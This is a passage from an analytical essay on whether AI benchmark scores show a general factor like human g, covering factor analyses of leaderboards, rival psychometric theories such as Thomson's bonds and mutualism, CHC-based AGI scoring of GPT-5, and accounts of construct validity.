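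The drop between the two middle periods has somewhat better support. On all five benchmarks, with seven models in each period, the first component fell from 92% to 77% of the variance. Krakauer concludes that developers had begun to specialise. But the earlier period covers thirteen months and the later one six, so a narrower range of models could also have caused the drop. If five benchmarks all correlate at 0.9, then 0.9 of each one's variance is shared, 0.1 is specific to it, and the first component accounts for 92% of the total. Among models that differ only half as much in the shared part, the shared variance falls to a quarter, or 0.225, while the specific variance stays at 0.1. The correlation is then 0.225/0.325, or 0.69, and the first component accounts for 75%, although no model has become more specialised.

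Newer data also count against a continuing fall in the first component's share of variance. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) reports eigenvalues of 2.46, 0.42 and 0.11 for nine leading models on three hard benchmarks in March 2026, so the first component captured 82%. Three benchmarks are too few to settle this, but *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found a share of 79% across more benchmarks for frontier models that August. The first eigenvalue was 9.53, and random data would rarely produce one above 1.79.

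### Negative correlations that arithmetic forces

Krakauer also removed the first component from the five-benchmark scores and examined the residual correlations. Seven of the ten were negative, and their average was −0.24. He took this as evidence of trade-offs beneath the general factor, in which "increasing capability on one dimension comes at the expense of another".

An average close to −0.24 would have appeared whether or not there were any trade-offs. The first component gave the five benchmarks nearly equal weights, from 0.44 to 0.46. With exactly equal weights, removing the component amounts to subtracting each model's average standardised score from its five separate scores. The five residuals then add up to zero for every model. If each of k residuals has variance v and each pair has covariance c, the variance of their sum is

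kv + k(k − 1)c = 0, which gives c/v = −1/(k − 1)

The ratio c/v is the correlation between two residuals. For five tests it is −0.25, almost exactly Krakauer's figure. If the correlation differs between pairs, some correlations can be positive, but others must then be more negative.

If a model improves at mathematics and its other four scores stay the same, its average rises, so those four scores fall relative to the average. This relative drop is not a trade-off, because the model is no worse at those tasks. To establish a real trade-off, one would have to show that training a model on one ability lowers its actual scores on another.

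The arithmetic fixes only the average, so the pattern of individual correlations could still be informative. MATH and GPQA Diamond had a residual correlation of +0.59, GSM8K and HumanEval +0.53, and GSM8K and GPQA Diamond −0.80. Krakauer interprets this as a reasoning group and an execution group. However, the correlation between MATH and GPQA Diamond fell from +0.92 in the second period to +0.13 in the third. The correlation between GSM8K and GPQA Diamond was negative in both periods, but difficulty could explain it. Scores on an easy test level off while those on a hard one are still rising, and a method that fits straight lines to such curves can separate easy tests from hard ones even when both measure the same thing.

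### What makes the factor larger or smaller

The choice of benchmarks has the most visible effect on the strength of the general factor. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reports that the first component explains 95% of the variance for ten models on 23 tasks, all in cybersecurity. Because the tasks were alike, this is not evidence of generality. *AGC-Bench* (2026) tested 83 models in six areas of creativity, and one factor accounted for 81.5% of the variance. Removing the part that fluid reasoning could predict lowered this only to 76.8%, so even a fairly specialised battery can have a strong factor of its own.

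Unusual tests can instead lower the correlations between scores. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models the picture version of Raven's matrices, a classic human reasoning test, and the scores correlated at 0.09 with the models' average on standard benchmarks. Ten models are too few to rule out a fairly strong relationship, but the result suggests that leaderboards with little visual material could overstate how general the factor is. Benchmarks that nearly every model has mastered also lower the correlations, because the small remaining differences in score are mostly noise.

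Differences in the models' release dates usually raise the correlations between benchmarks. Epoch AI cites a benchmark whose results run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Epoch AI adds that this helps explain some high correlations between benchmarks on which current models differ.

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026), model size similarly accounted for a good part of the general factor but left most of it in place. The study used 4,395 openly available models and 19 sets of reasoning questions. The average rank correlation between scores on different sets was 0.64. After Kearns removed what a model's number of parameters (the values it learns in training) could predict, the average fell to 0.48, and the first eigenvalue fell from 11.70 to 9.34 out of 19.

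Parallel analysis kept five factors in Kearns's raw scores, compared with one in most other studies. Sample size partly explains the difference. With thousands of models, chance produces only tiny correlations, so parallel analysis can detect small factors that it would miss with 19 models.

The scale of the scores matters too. In Kearns's first model, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the factors explained together. When Kearns stretched the scores near the top and bottom of the scale to allow for S-shaped progress, two factors of similar size replaced it, at 41% and 37%. Kearns attributes the loss of the dominant factor to a combined model that also includes size, but the split was almost the same without size, so the rescaling must have caused most of the change. A similar transformation raised the factor's share in *One Capability or Many?*, so such changes do not always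 weaken it. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) also found one factor across a leaderboard's benchmarks, but the correlations that the factor left unexplained changed when the scores were normalised.

Developers often publish many slightly altered versions of one model, which creates a problem that human testing hardly has. If someone entered every model ten times, the correlations would not change, but a parallel analysis would count the copies as ten times as much evidence. Uneven copying would also change the correlations. A hundred variants of a weak model and a hundred of a strong one would produce nearly perfect correlations among all the benchmarks on which the strong model scores higher. If the sample contained only variants of a single model, they would differ mainly by noise and by what each developer had tuned them for, which would weaken the factor.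 Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models and discarded 85% of them, for reasons such as similar scores or names. Their results barely changed between samples of 2,415, 1,599 and 591 models, so duplicates probably do not explain the factor they found.

Average correlations are easier to compare across studies than the percentage of variance explained by the first component, because that percentage tends to be higher when a battery has fewer tests. The table gives both. Where a study published no average correlation, the table gives an estimate calculated from its eigenvalues or loadings, marked "about".

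| Analysis | Models | Tests | First component or factor | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* | 10 | 23 | 95% | about 0.95 |
| Krakauer, raw scores | 19 | 5 | 90% | about 0.87 |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 | 82% | about 0.78 |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% | about 0.75 |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% | 0.73 |
| *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* | 9 | 3 | 82% | about 0.73 |
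| Krakauer, time trend removed | 19 | 5 | 77% | 0.71 |
| Kearns, raw scores | 4,395 | 19 | 62% | 0.64 (ranks) |
| Burnell and colleagues (2023) | 29 | 27 | at least 58% | 0.56 |
| Kearns, model size removed | 4,395 | 19 | 49% | 0.48 (ranks) |

The positive manifold, in which scores on different tests all correlate positively, is well established for language models on standard benchmarks. It appears in samples of very different sizes, and a substantial general factor remains after researchers control for release date or model size. The strength of that factor and the number of smaller factors are unsettled. An estimate of strength such as 66% or 90% describes a particular set of models and tests, so a change from one year to the next means little unless both stay comparable.

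For the AGI Score, the largest gap in the evidence is that leaderboard batteries hardly test long-term memory storage or speed, on which GPT-5 did no better than GPT-4.

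## Whether a general factor is a cause or a summary

AI benchmark scores have a general factor, but that doesn't explain why a model that is good at one thing tends to be good at others. The general factor in human test scores doesn't explain the same pattern in people either, and psychologists disagree about what does.

### The case for a real ability

Realists hold that people differ in a general ability and that the general factor measures it. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

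1. Scores on very different mental tests correlate positively almost wherever psychologists have looked.
2. The general factor comes out nearly the same whichever tests go into the battery.
3. It predicts success at school and at work.
4. A general ability would explain all of this.
5. Nothing else explains it as well, so people probably have one.

The second premise matters because a general factor (g) that was an accident of test choice should change when the tests change. Krakauer cites independently built batteries whose general factors correlated above 0.95. He credits much of the modern case for g to Arthur Jensen, who called it a "distillate" of cognitive performance, and to Linda Gottfredson, who stressed its links with job performance, education and health. Arden and Plomin add that g is more reliable than height and weight measured in a doctor's office (*Scant evidence for Spearman's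 law of diminishing returns in middle childhood*).

Realists have had more trouble identifying the ability. Spearman suggested "mental energy". Later candidates include processing speed, working memory, brain size and neural efficiency. *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas et al., 2006) accepts that these play a major role in intelligence, but notes that psychologists have not agreed on any of them as the single cause of g.

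### The charge of reification

In *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould popularized the charge that g is reified, meaning that an abstraction is treated as a thing. Shalizi (2007) gives a statistician's version in *g, a Statistical Myth*.

Shalizi's main point is that when all tests correlate positively, algebra guarantees a general factor on which every test has a positive loading, whatever produced the correlations. To find out how large a factor could arise by chance, he filled correlation tables for five imaginary tests with random positive numbers. On average, a single factor accounted for 47% of the variance, about as much as in batteries of tests given to people. When he kept every correlation below 0.5, the factor still accounted for 29%.

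He also analysed ten measurements of different car models. The leading factor rose with price, weight, engine size and every other measurement except fuel economy, so it roughly meant "big car". The factor is a fair description of the cars, but a car's score on it doesn't cause the car to have a big engine.

Intelligence tests are also selected in a partly circular way. Psychologists validate a new test partly by showing that it correlates with existing ones, so tests that would weaken the general factor tend to be discarded. In one of Shalizi's random examples, dropping the variable that fit the factor least well raised the factor's share of the variance from 56% to 68%. This objection is probably weaker for AI, since benchmark designers usually look for tasks that current models fail, whether or not the results will correlate with older benchmarks.

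Shalizi points out that a sum can predict outcomes without being a cause. A score that combined IQ, physical fitness and good looks might predict success in life better than IQ does, but nobody would take it for a single trait. He answers the argument from heritability in the same way. Height and blood fat levels are both heritable, so their sum is too.

None of this refutes premise 4. Shalizi compares factor analysis to a stopped clock, which may happen to show the right time but is no evidence of it. A commenter in *g, a statistical myth*, on the forum LessWrong, wanted something beyond this criticism, a believable model of thought that fits the data without anything like g. Psychologists have proposed three mechanisms that could supply one.

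### Thomson's independent elements

Godfrey Thomson, a critic of Spearman, proposed in 1916 that the mind contains many small elements, which he called bonds, and that each test draws on a sample of them. Suppose there are N independent elements, each with a variance of 1 across people. A test score is the sum of the elements the test draws on.

If every test draws a random share p of the pool, a score has a variance of pN. Two tests have p²N elements in common on average, and only these contribute to the covariance. The correlation is therefore

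r = p²N / pN = p

With 1,000 elements and p = 0.6, each test uses 600 elements and any two tests share about 360, so they correlate at 360/600, or 0.6. For five such tests, the first eigenvalue is 1 + 4 × 0.6 = 3.4, so the first component captures 3.4/5, or 68%, of the variance, the same percentage as in Spearman's school marks. The model produces this result without containing a general ability. Only about 78 elements (0.6⁵ of the pool) would appear in all five tests, and they would account for 13% of the variance in each.

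The model also reproduces the result in the realists' second premise. The average scores on two separate batteries of 15 such tests would correlate at 0.96, because each average closely tracks the total for the whole pool.

Shalizi ran a less tidy version, in which the number of abilities varied from test to test, with 11 tests, 2,766 independent abilities and 1,000 simulated people. One factor accounted for 48% of the variance, and the scores passed a standard statistical check of whether one factor was enough. The 48% was unusually high, as the average over a thousand repeats was 29%. He concedes that one factor fits the simulated scores too well, since real intelligence batteries fail the same check.

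Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, defends Spearman by arguing that Thomson's model restates Spearman's ideas from a different starting point, and that Thomson did not offer it as a literal account of the mind. The arithmetic partly supports the first claim. In the worked example, each test correlates with the total of all 1,000 elements at √0.6, or 0.77. By the product rule, a factor with loadings of 0.77 produces correlations of 0.6, so the total accounts for the correlations between tests as well as Spearman's factor does. But the total is still a sum, so two people can have the same total with few strengths in common, and it can rise only if particular elements do.

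Because a test's loading in this model is √p, a test that draws on few elements should load weakly. Jensen and Hans Eysenck objected that some very narrow tests load strongly, that some apparently unrelated tests correlate highly, and that some brain injuries damage one ability and spare the rest. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, doubt that these findings are robust. More correlations of the same kind are unlikely to settle the matter. Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary (2013), in *Measuring mental capacity*, fitted an updated version of Thomson's model and concluded that it was statistically indistinguishable from Spearman's, although the two models imply very different accounts of the brain.

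### Mutualism and process overlap

Van der Maas and colleagues borrowed their alternative from ecology. In their theory, called mutualism, abilities start out unrelated and help one another grow during childhood. A larger vocabulary makes reasoning easier, for instance, and better reasoning helps a child work out new words. Each ability xᵢ grows according to

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ, summed over the other abilities j

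Here aᵢ is the ability's growth rate, Kᵢ is the limit it would reach alone, and Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps it. Growth stops when xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ. The simulation used 16 abilities, independent limits and M = 0.05 for every pair of abilities. With those values, each final level is proportional to Kᵢ plus a fifth of the sum of all 16 limits. Every final level includes this same sum, so any two abilities correlate at 0.51.

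The simulation of 1,000 people gave correlations close to 0.5, and a one-factor model fitted them well. Van der Maas and colleagues then removed the mutual help between abilities and made the limits on those abilities correlate at 0.5, as they would if people differed in a general ability. The results looked almost identical. The version with mutual help also reproduced the layered structure of real test batteries when links were stronger within groups of abilities than between them.

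Mutualism seems to imply that the general factor should strengthen as children grow. Gignac tested this in *Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory* (2013) on 5,200 people aged 2.5 to 90. He found only a weak rise up to about age 10, and much or all of it may have come from differences in the number of subtests. Van der Maas and a colleague have disputed the premise of his test.

Process overlap theory is closer to Thomson's view, but it identifies some of the elements. Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021), in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, explain that test questions draw on specialised processes, such as verbal or spatial ones, and on executive processes that control attention. Many tests use executive processes, although no single process is necessary for every question. Strength in one spatial process can make up for weakness in another, but not for weak attention,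 so the chance of a correct answer is the chance of managing the specialised part multiplied by the chance of managing the executive part. Someone with a 90% chance of managing the spatial part of a puzzle and a 50% chance of managing the executive part solves it 45% of the time, and perfect spatial skill would raise that only to 50%.

A bottleneck of this kind would make scores on many tests rise and fall together. Kovacs and Conway, in *What Is IQ?*, accordingly treat IQ as an index computed from abilities rather than a measure of one underlying ability. On their view, IQ resembles a stock index, which summarises share prices without moving them, rather than temperature, which makes the readings of even poor thermometers agree. Conway and colleagues admit that the bottleneck theory has not specified which executive processes matter or how they relate.

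### Differences between people and the make-up of one person

A general factor describes how people differ, not how any one of them thinks. Serpico and Frixione (2018), in *Can the g Factor Play a Role in Artificial General Intelligence Research?*, call the statistical g a property of a population, citing a similar argument by the psychologists Denny Borsboom and Conor Dolan. In the mutualism simulation, two people may get the same high score on the factor, one because of high limits on memory and the other because of high limits on language. Neither person has a part that corresponds to the factor.

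The absence of a general factor also doesn't show that there is no general ability. If everyone had the same amount of a general ability, it could be essential to every test and still produce no factor, because factor analysis only detects differences between people.

A feature that every AI model has to the same degree cannot explain why some score higher than others, and neither can training text that they all learned from equally. This is a problem for Krakauer's suggestion that the general factor in AI might reflect a mechanism the models share, such as the transformer, the neural network design behind nearly all large language models. Shared design and data can still matter indirectly, by determining which skills improve when a developer adds computing power.

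### Known causes in AI

Models differ enormously in training compute, the amount of calculation used to train them, and more compute tends to improve many skills at once. Developers also differ in how much good data they have. As Krakauer notes, they optimise for well-known benchmarks, a feedback loop that human testing lacks. A rich laboratory can pay separately for better mathematics data, coding data and exam performance. Its models would then outscore other models on every test even if improving one skill did nothing for the others.

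AI scores therefore have common causes, as realists believe human scores do, but a cause such as a model's training budget is not an ability. A general factor can also be strong when each skill depends only weakly on the common cause. Suppose compute accounted for only 1% of the variance between models in each of many small skills, so that any two skills correlated at 0.01. Two benchmarks that each drew on 600 of these skills, with none in common, would correlate at 600 × 0.01/(1 + 599 × 0.01), or 0.86, because the influence of compute adds up across the skills while the differences specific to each skill mostly cancel out. Leaderboard correlations of about 0.7 are therefore compatible with skills that are almost uncorrelated.

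The leaderboard studies are observational, since they compare the models developers happened to release. Kearns controlled for model size, but size is only a rough proxy for compute and does not reflect data quality. Krakauer tried to separate a shared mechanism from a statistical artefact by checking whether the same benchmarks clustered together in two successive periods. His results were mixed, and he had eight models or fewer in each period. Even stable clusters would not have settled the question, because Thomson's model also produces them if some tests consistently share more elements than others.

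Experiments could do better. Psychologists cannot raise the same child twice with different amounts of schooling, but AI researchers can train the same design twice and change one thing. The rival explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Experiment | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| General ability | Train a model further on one kind of task | Unrelated tasks improve as well |
| Thomson's elements | Train a model further on one kind of task | Only tasks that share elements with it improve |
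| Mutualism | Withhold the data for one skill during training | Other skills develop more slowly |
| Process overlap | Relieve one bottleneck, such as memory | Every test that depends on it improves |
| Developers' resources | Spend the same budget on one skill instead of many | Scores on different tests come apart |

GPT-6.2 Astra improved at the ARC-AGI-3 games once software preserved its hidden reasoning between moves, which resembles what the process-overlap row describes. Researchers would need to test the same change across a varied battery to show whether this bottleneck in retaining reasoning contributes to the general factor. For large models, several of the explanations are probably true at once.

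### Serpico and Frixione's warning

Serpico and Frixione argue that AGI researchers cannot safely rely on the psychometric idea of general intelligence. They distinguish projects that emulate human intelligence, matching its behaviour by any method, from projects that simulate it by copying its mechanisms as well. A simulation needs a real mechanism to copy, and the statistical g is not one. Links between g and features of the brain have often been weak or hard to replicate, and most neuroscientific theories explain intelligence through several processes. Serpico and Frixione therefore question the AI researcher Pei Wang's proposal to build a system around one general-purpose mechanism. They allow that g, as assessed by IQ tests, might help to evaluate a system that only emulates human behaviour.

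The best reply to Serpico and Frixione is that a machine could have a general ability even if no human does, because facts about brains do not limit what engineers can build. Their advice to assemble specialised parts also looks weaker now, since the most capable systems since 2018 have come from training large networks on very broad data. But a general training method need not produce a general ability, because it could instead give a network thousands of separate skills. Their objection to treating g as a mechanism therefore still holds. They may even concede too much about evaluation, since a factor that summarises differences between people need not summarise differences between machines.

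### Which definitions need a general ability

In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) separate two ideas that people often merge when discussing intelligence. Generality is a model's expected performance on tasks drawn from some environment. Realism adds the claim that this performance comes from a hidden property. They argue that evaluators need only generality, and show that models' results on ARC-AGI do not track their results on LMArena, a leaderboard of human preferences. This counts against using ARC-AGI as a proxy for overall usefulness, but it does not rule out a real underlying ability, since a poor test of one would produce the same mismatch.

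Their proposed measure of generality has a flaw. Because two models can have the same average and fail on very different tasks, they also measure generality as the inverse of how widely a model's successes spread across levels of difficulty. By that formula, a model that solves every task up to difficulty 2 gets a lower generality score than one that solves every task only up to difficulty 1. But the separation of generality from realism does not depend on the formula, and it is a good way to sort the AGI definitions.

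Most of these definitions of AGI require only breadth. A system could reach an AGI Score of 100%, or exceed the human median on all ten DeepMind faculties, with one general ability or with thousands of unrelated skills. The same is true of Morris and colleagues' levels, OpenAI's charter, and Legg and Hutter's formula. A partial AGI Score is a good summary only if there is a general factor, but that factor need not be caused by a general ability. A profit target requires neither breadth nor a general ability.

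Chollet's definition requires a real capacity, but not g in the statistical sense, since a single system could learn efficiently even with no population to compare it with. A high score on the ARC tests also supports conclusions about unfamiliar tasks only if that capacity exists. A general factor among existing models would justify such conclusions only for new models built in much the same way. If a developer trained a model heavily on puzzle games, the correlations among earlier models would be a poor guide to its other abilities.

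## Human abilities as a checklist for machines

A system could pass every item on a list of abilities without having a general ability, so a definition based on breadth depends heavily on the list. Hendrycks and colleagues took theirs from CHC theory, which they call "the most empirically validated model of human cognition". They refer readers to two 2019 articles on its strengths and limitations, one by the psychologists Gary Canivez and Eric Youngstrom and one by John Wasserman.

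### Whether broad abilities add anything to g

Canivez and like-minded researchers want testers to stop interpreting broad-ability scores. McGrew, Schneider and colleagues (2023), who reject this position, describe it in *A Psychometric Network Analysis of CHC Intelligence Measures*. On this view, testers can measure g reliably in individuals and use it to predict important outcomes, but the broad scores are unreliable and add negligible information.

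A score for a broad ability can look reliable and still add little beyond the general factor. Suppose two tests each have a loading of 0.8 on a broad ability, and the ability has a loading of 0.8 on the general factor. The ability accounts for 78% of the variance in the two tests' combined score. But the general factor accounts for 50 of those 78 percentage points, and only 28 are specific to the ability. Canivez's group uses statistical models that link the general factor directly to every test and attribute only the remaining shared variance to the broad abilities.

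Timothy Keith and others instead place the broad abilities between g and the tests. In their studies, some broad abilities help predict achievement in particular school subjects even when the model includes g. McGrew and colleagues agree with Keith but concede that the extra predictive power is modest and that nobody has settled how much is enough to matter.

McGrew and colleagues also object that the rival models assume a dominant g. They therefore analysed Woodcock-Johnson IV scores from people aged 9 to 19 without a general factor. They linked each pair of tests by the correlation that remained after controlling for all the other tests, and the tests still grouped largely into CHC's broad abilities. The groups therefore don't depend on assuming g, although this doesn't show that the scores are useful. McGrew and colleagues suggest that a broad score may be a summary, like a student's grade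 average, with no single ability behind it.

Long-term learning was an exception. McGrew and colleagues left its two tests out of the main analysis, and they came to doubt the battery's score for that ability after adding the tests later. GPT-5 scored zero on an ability that a leading human battery may not measure well.

Critics also call the evidence for CHC theory circular, because the developers of the Woodcock-Johnson tests designed them around the theory and then cited the results in its support. McGrew, who worked on the tests, broadly accepts this criticism for the early years but considers it no longer relevant. He cites an analysis of six batteries, with more than 3,900 people, that supported the CHC classification of 65 out of 66 tests. This is good evidence that the theory doesn't depend on one battery, but it is probably not fully independent, since Hendrycks and colleagues themselves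 say that almost all the major clinical batteries moved towards CHC designs in the late 1990s and 2000s.

The dispute over g matters less for AI. If a person's broad scores add little information beyond the total, a tester loses little by reporting only the total. But a reader couldn't tell from GPT-5's total of 57% that it got full marks in mathematics and none in memory storage.

### Where a machine's abilities divide

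Because CHC theory is based on differences between people, it may leave out abilities that almost all adults have to the same degree, even if machines are bad at them. For example, the ability to resume an errand after an interruption probably doesn't distinguish between healthy adults very well.

A single gap in a machine's design can also lower its scores on several human abilities. A text-only model loses about 28 of the 100 points, made up of nearly all the points for visual and auditory processing and the 8 of 10 working-memory points that Hendrycks and colleagues assign to sounds, images and combinations of media. GPT-5's working-memory score of 4 consists of 2 out of 2 for text and 2 out of 8 for everything else. For this model, separating text from other media may be more natural than separating working memory from reading. Leaderboard data can't yet show which division is better.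 Ilić and Gignac failed to recover four CHC abilities as separate factors, but their tests were too narrow to rule them out.

The list of abilities is not fixed even for people. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reproduces a CHC table with 16 broad abilities, including smell, touch and movement. *Age and Sex Invariance of the Woodcock-Johnson IV Tests of Cognitive Abilities* counts about ten, with long-term storage and retrieval as a single ability, and says that test batteries commonly measure seven of them. McGrew describes a recent revision that separates storage from retrieval and adds emotional intelligence. Kyllonen notes that CHC theory is one of many taxonomies of human abilities.

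These choices change the total. If storage and retrieval are averaged into one ability, GPT-5 gets 55 points out of 90, or 61%. If mathematics and reading and writing are instead excluded because schools teach them, it gets 37 out of 80, or 46%. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the AGI Score with using a list of abilities that its proponents cannot revise. That seems generous, since McGrew helped create CHC theory and is a co-author of the AGI definition.

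### Whether tools count

Memory storage is the hardest case. The sample questions test whether a system can recall a grocery list, a person it met yesterday or the ending of a draft novel. GPT-5 scored zero on all three parts of the ability, but software around a model can supply much of what these tasks require. A long context window can hold earlier conversations, and retrieval-augmented generation searches a store of documents and adds the relevant passages to the prompt.

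Hendrycks and colleagues call workarounds such as long contexts and retrieval "capability contortions". They argue that long contexts require a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention and don't scale to tasks that take days or weeks. They also argue that retrieval hides the fact that the model can't reliably recall what it learned in training and has no lasting memory of its own experience.

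The argument from poor performance doesn't justify a rule against tools, because if a long context fails after three weeks, a three-week memory test will reveal that. The rule needs the further claim that the score should describe the model's own abilities, which requires a boundary between the model and its tools. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a genuine long-term memory could be an added module that keeps adjusting the model's weights. An added component can therefore count as part of the model, and the boundary seems to depend on whether it changes the weights or only looks something up.

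That line is hard to apply consistently. Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-5 in "Auto" mode, where the model sometimes writes out intermediate steps before answering. When it does, it is arguably using a strength in writing to make up for a weakness in reasoning, yet nobody deducts points for this.

Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, uses the example of a law firm's research assistant, whose model, legal database, retrieval settings, prompts and citation checker should be tested together. The firm's evidence covers only that configuration. This is the right approach if the question is whether the assistant can do the work. A person with a poor memory and a good diary may keep every appointment, and a memory test and an attendance record would both be accurate. An evaluator could publish both kinds of result for an AI system, as long as it is clear which tools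 the system had.

### What a point is worth

Adding ability scores raises the problem of commensurability, which Reynolds defines as whether differences on the component scores have a common meaning. Putting two scores on a scale from 0 to 10 doesn't make a one-point difference mean the same thing on both. In the AGI Score, all of calculus is worth 2 points, while planning and moving a mouse pointer quickly are worth 1 point each.

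Publishers of human tests partly solve this problem by scaling each broad score against the same population, so a score of 115 is equally rare for vocabulary and for processing speed. Equal rarity doesn't imply equal importance, but it gives the scores a shared interpretation. Google DeepMind's proposed percentiles would do the same. The AGI Score has no norms, so its points have only the value its authors assign.

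Hendrycks and colleagues weight the abilities equally "to prioritize breadth", but as Reynolds points out, components that vary more still contribute more to differences in the total. Reasoning, mathematics and auditory processing account for 19 of the 30 points that separate GPT-5 from GPT-4, although they make up only 30% of the weight.

### Letting strengths offset weaknesses

A separate question is compensability, or whether a gain in one ability may make up for a failure in another. Adding up ability scores always allows this. Reynolds considers it acceptable for a descriptive index, but not where a single failure can ruin the result. For example, skill at arithmetic does not make up for a legal assistant citing a nonexistent case.

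Fares Fourati's *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, which first appeared in October 2025, makes the amount of compensation adjustable. It uses the power mean of the n ability scores s₁ to sₙ:

Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

When p = 1, this is the arithmetic mean. Lowering p gives weak scores more influence. As p approaches 0, the formula approaches the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the n scores. At p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, and as p falls towards minus infinity it approaches the lowest score.

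GPT-5's published scores are 9, 10, 10, 7, 4, 0, 4, 4, 6 and 3. Their arithmetic mean is 5.7 out of 10, or 57%. At p = 0.5, the average of the square roots is 2.215, and squaring it gives 4.9, or 49%. The geometric mean and the minimum are both zero because one score is zero.

Fourati averages Mₚ over all values of p from −1 to 1 and gets 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4. The calculation replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, since the formula would otherwise divide by zero when p is negative, so the paper reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5 instead of zero. The size of the replacement is arbitrary, and treating a zero as 1% would have given a geometric mean of about 39%. The paper also starts from a total of 58%, not 57%.

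The measure exposes a weakness that the arithmetic mean hides, but GPT-5's result depends almost entirely on storage. The geometric mean of the other nine abilities is 58%, not far below their arithmetic mean of 63%. Fourati considers a hypothetical model that scores 3 out of 10 for storage and otherwise matches GPT-5. Its arithmetic mean would be only 60%, but its coherence score would more than double, to about 54%. A system with nine perfect scores and no storage would have a coherence score a little under 40%.

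Strict rules are also very sensitive to how someone draws up the list and whether tools count:

| How GPT-5 is scored | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten abilities, as published | 57% | 0% | 0% |
| Without mathematics, reading and writing | 46% | 0% | 0% |
| Storage and retrieval as one ability | 61% | 54% | 20% |
| Full marks for storage, if tools count | 67% | 61% | 30% |

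Merging storage with retrieval raises the arithmetic mean by 4 points and the geometric mean by 54 for the same model. Finer lists of abilities tend to have more zeros, which sharply lower the geometric mean. When Fourati applied the geometric mean to the parts of each ability, GPT-5's reasoning score fell from 70% to 19%, or to 5% with the parts weighted equally. A strict rule like the geometric mean therefore needs a better justification for its list than the arithmetic mean does, and CHC theory's shifting categories don't provide one.

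Fourati argues that 24% is more realistic than 58% because it is closer to GPT-5's results on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which were about 10% to 18% depending on the version. This is weak support because the percentage of puzzles a model solves depends on how hard the designers made them, so a similar number on another scale could easily be a coincidence.

No single rule seems right for every purpose. The minimum gives GPT-4, GPT-5 and a program that can do nothing the same score, so it can't track progress between them. The arithmetic mean tracks that progress but can't show whether a missing ability would prevent a system from doing a particular job. All these rules give 100% only when every ability scores 100%, so the choice of rule affects partial scores but not whether a system meets the definition.

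### Breadth without a theory of the machine

The best defence of the checklist is that it keeps a test battery from consisting entirely of one familiar kind of task. Reynolds observes that CHC theory can organise a battery's content in this way without establishing that AI abilities have the same structure as human ones. Similarly, a house surveyor's list covers the roof, the wiring and the drains without implying that the condition of one causes the condition of another.

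The AGI Score does well as a list of what to test. It revealed that two leading models had no memory storage, which a list assembled from popular benchmarks would probably have missed. Neither the dispute over g nor the failure to find CHC factors in AI systems undermines that finding.

But the modest defence, that the list only ensures variety, doesn't justify Hendrycks and colleagues in rejecting workarounds. By that standard, a system that remembers last week's meeting by searching a database has passed the memory item. To reject that result, they need evidence that human memory is the right model for a machine's, or that the workaround fails on tasks that matter.

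Success on a varied list of abilities also can't establish competence outside that list. Reynolds points out that a generally capable system would be expected to succeed in law, mathematics, coding and spatial reasoning, but so would a system that needs familiar interfaces, fixed inputs and short tasks. Adding a fifth subject in the same format wouldn't distinguish between the two. An evaluator would have to change the conditions, for example by setting tasks that last for weeks or altering the information while the system is working.

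## Construct validity: what a capability score means

GPT-5 got 7 out of 10 for on-the-spot reasoning in the AGI Score. That could mean it reasons fairly well, or only that it is fairly good at the kinds of puzzles in the test. Which reading is justified depends on the score's construct validity, the degree to which evidence supports treating it as a measure of the named construct, here on-the-spot reasoning. Psychologists have argued since the 1950s about what that evidence should be.

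### Four accounts of validity

The oldest account is Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl's 1955 argument that a construct gets its meaning from a network of predicted relations. In CHC theory, for example, people who reason well should also tend to have good working memory. A reasoning test is valid if its scores correlate with scores on other tests as the network predicts. High correlations that the theory predicts are convergent evidence, and low correlations that it predicts are discriminant evidence.

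In 1989 Samuel Messick shifted attention from the test to what people do with its scores. He treated validity as one overall judgement, based on the content of the questions, how test-takers arrive at their answers, how scores relate to each other and to outside measures, and the consequences of using the scores. Michael Kane later turned this into a procedure in which the tester writes out the intended interpretation as a chain of inferences and supports each one with its own evidence. The chain might run from the answers to performance on similar questions, then to reasoning ability, then to a decision.

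Denny Borsboom and colleagues rejected most of this in 2004. In their view, a test is valid if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Even large correlations with other tests can't establish that.

Suppose a company gives 50 AI models a set of logic puzzles labelled "reasoning". The scores correlate strongly with other reasoning tests, moderately with working memory and hardly at all with emotional intelligence. Models with larger training budgets score higher, and nobody has found a reasoning mechanism inside any of them. The company wants to use the scores to choose a model for reviewing contracts.

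| Account | Is the benchmark valid? |
|---|---|
| Cronbach and Meehl | So far, yes. The correlations match the predictions. |
| Messick | Undecided. Nobody has studied what happens when companies choose models this way. |
| Kane | For similar puzzles, probably. The step to contracts has no evidence. |
| Borsboom and colleagues | Not established. Training budgets could produce the same correlations. |

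Now suppose researchers find a circuit that performs deduction, and puzzle scores fall sharply when they switch it off. Suppose also that puzzle scores don't correlate with working memory in a larger sample of models. Borsboom's condition then looks much closer to being met, but under Cronbach and Meehl's account there is a failed prediction to explain.

### The case for a network of relations

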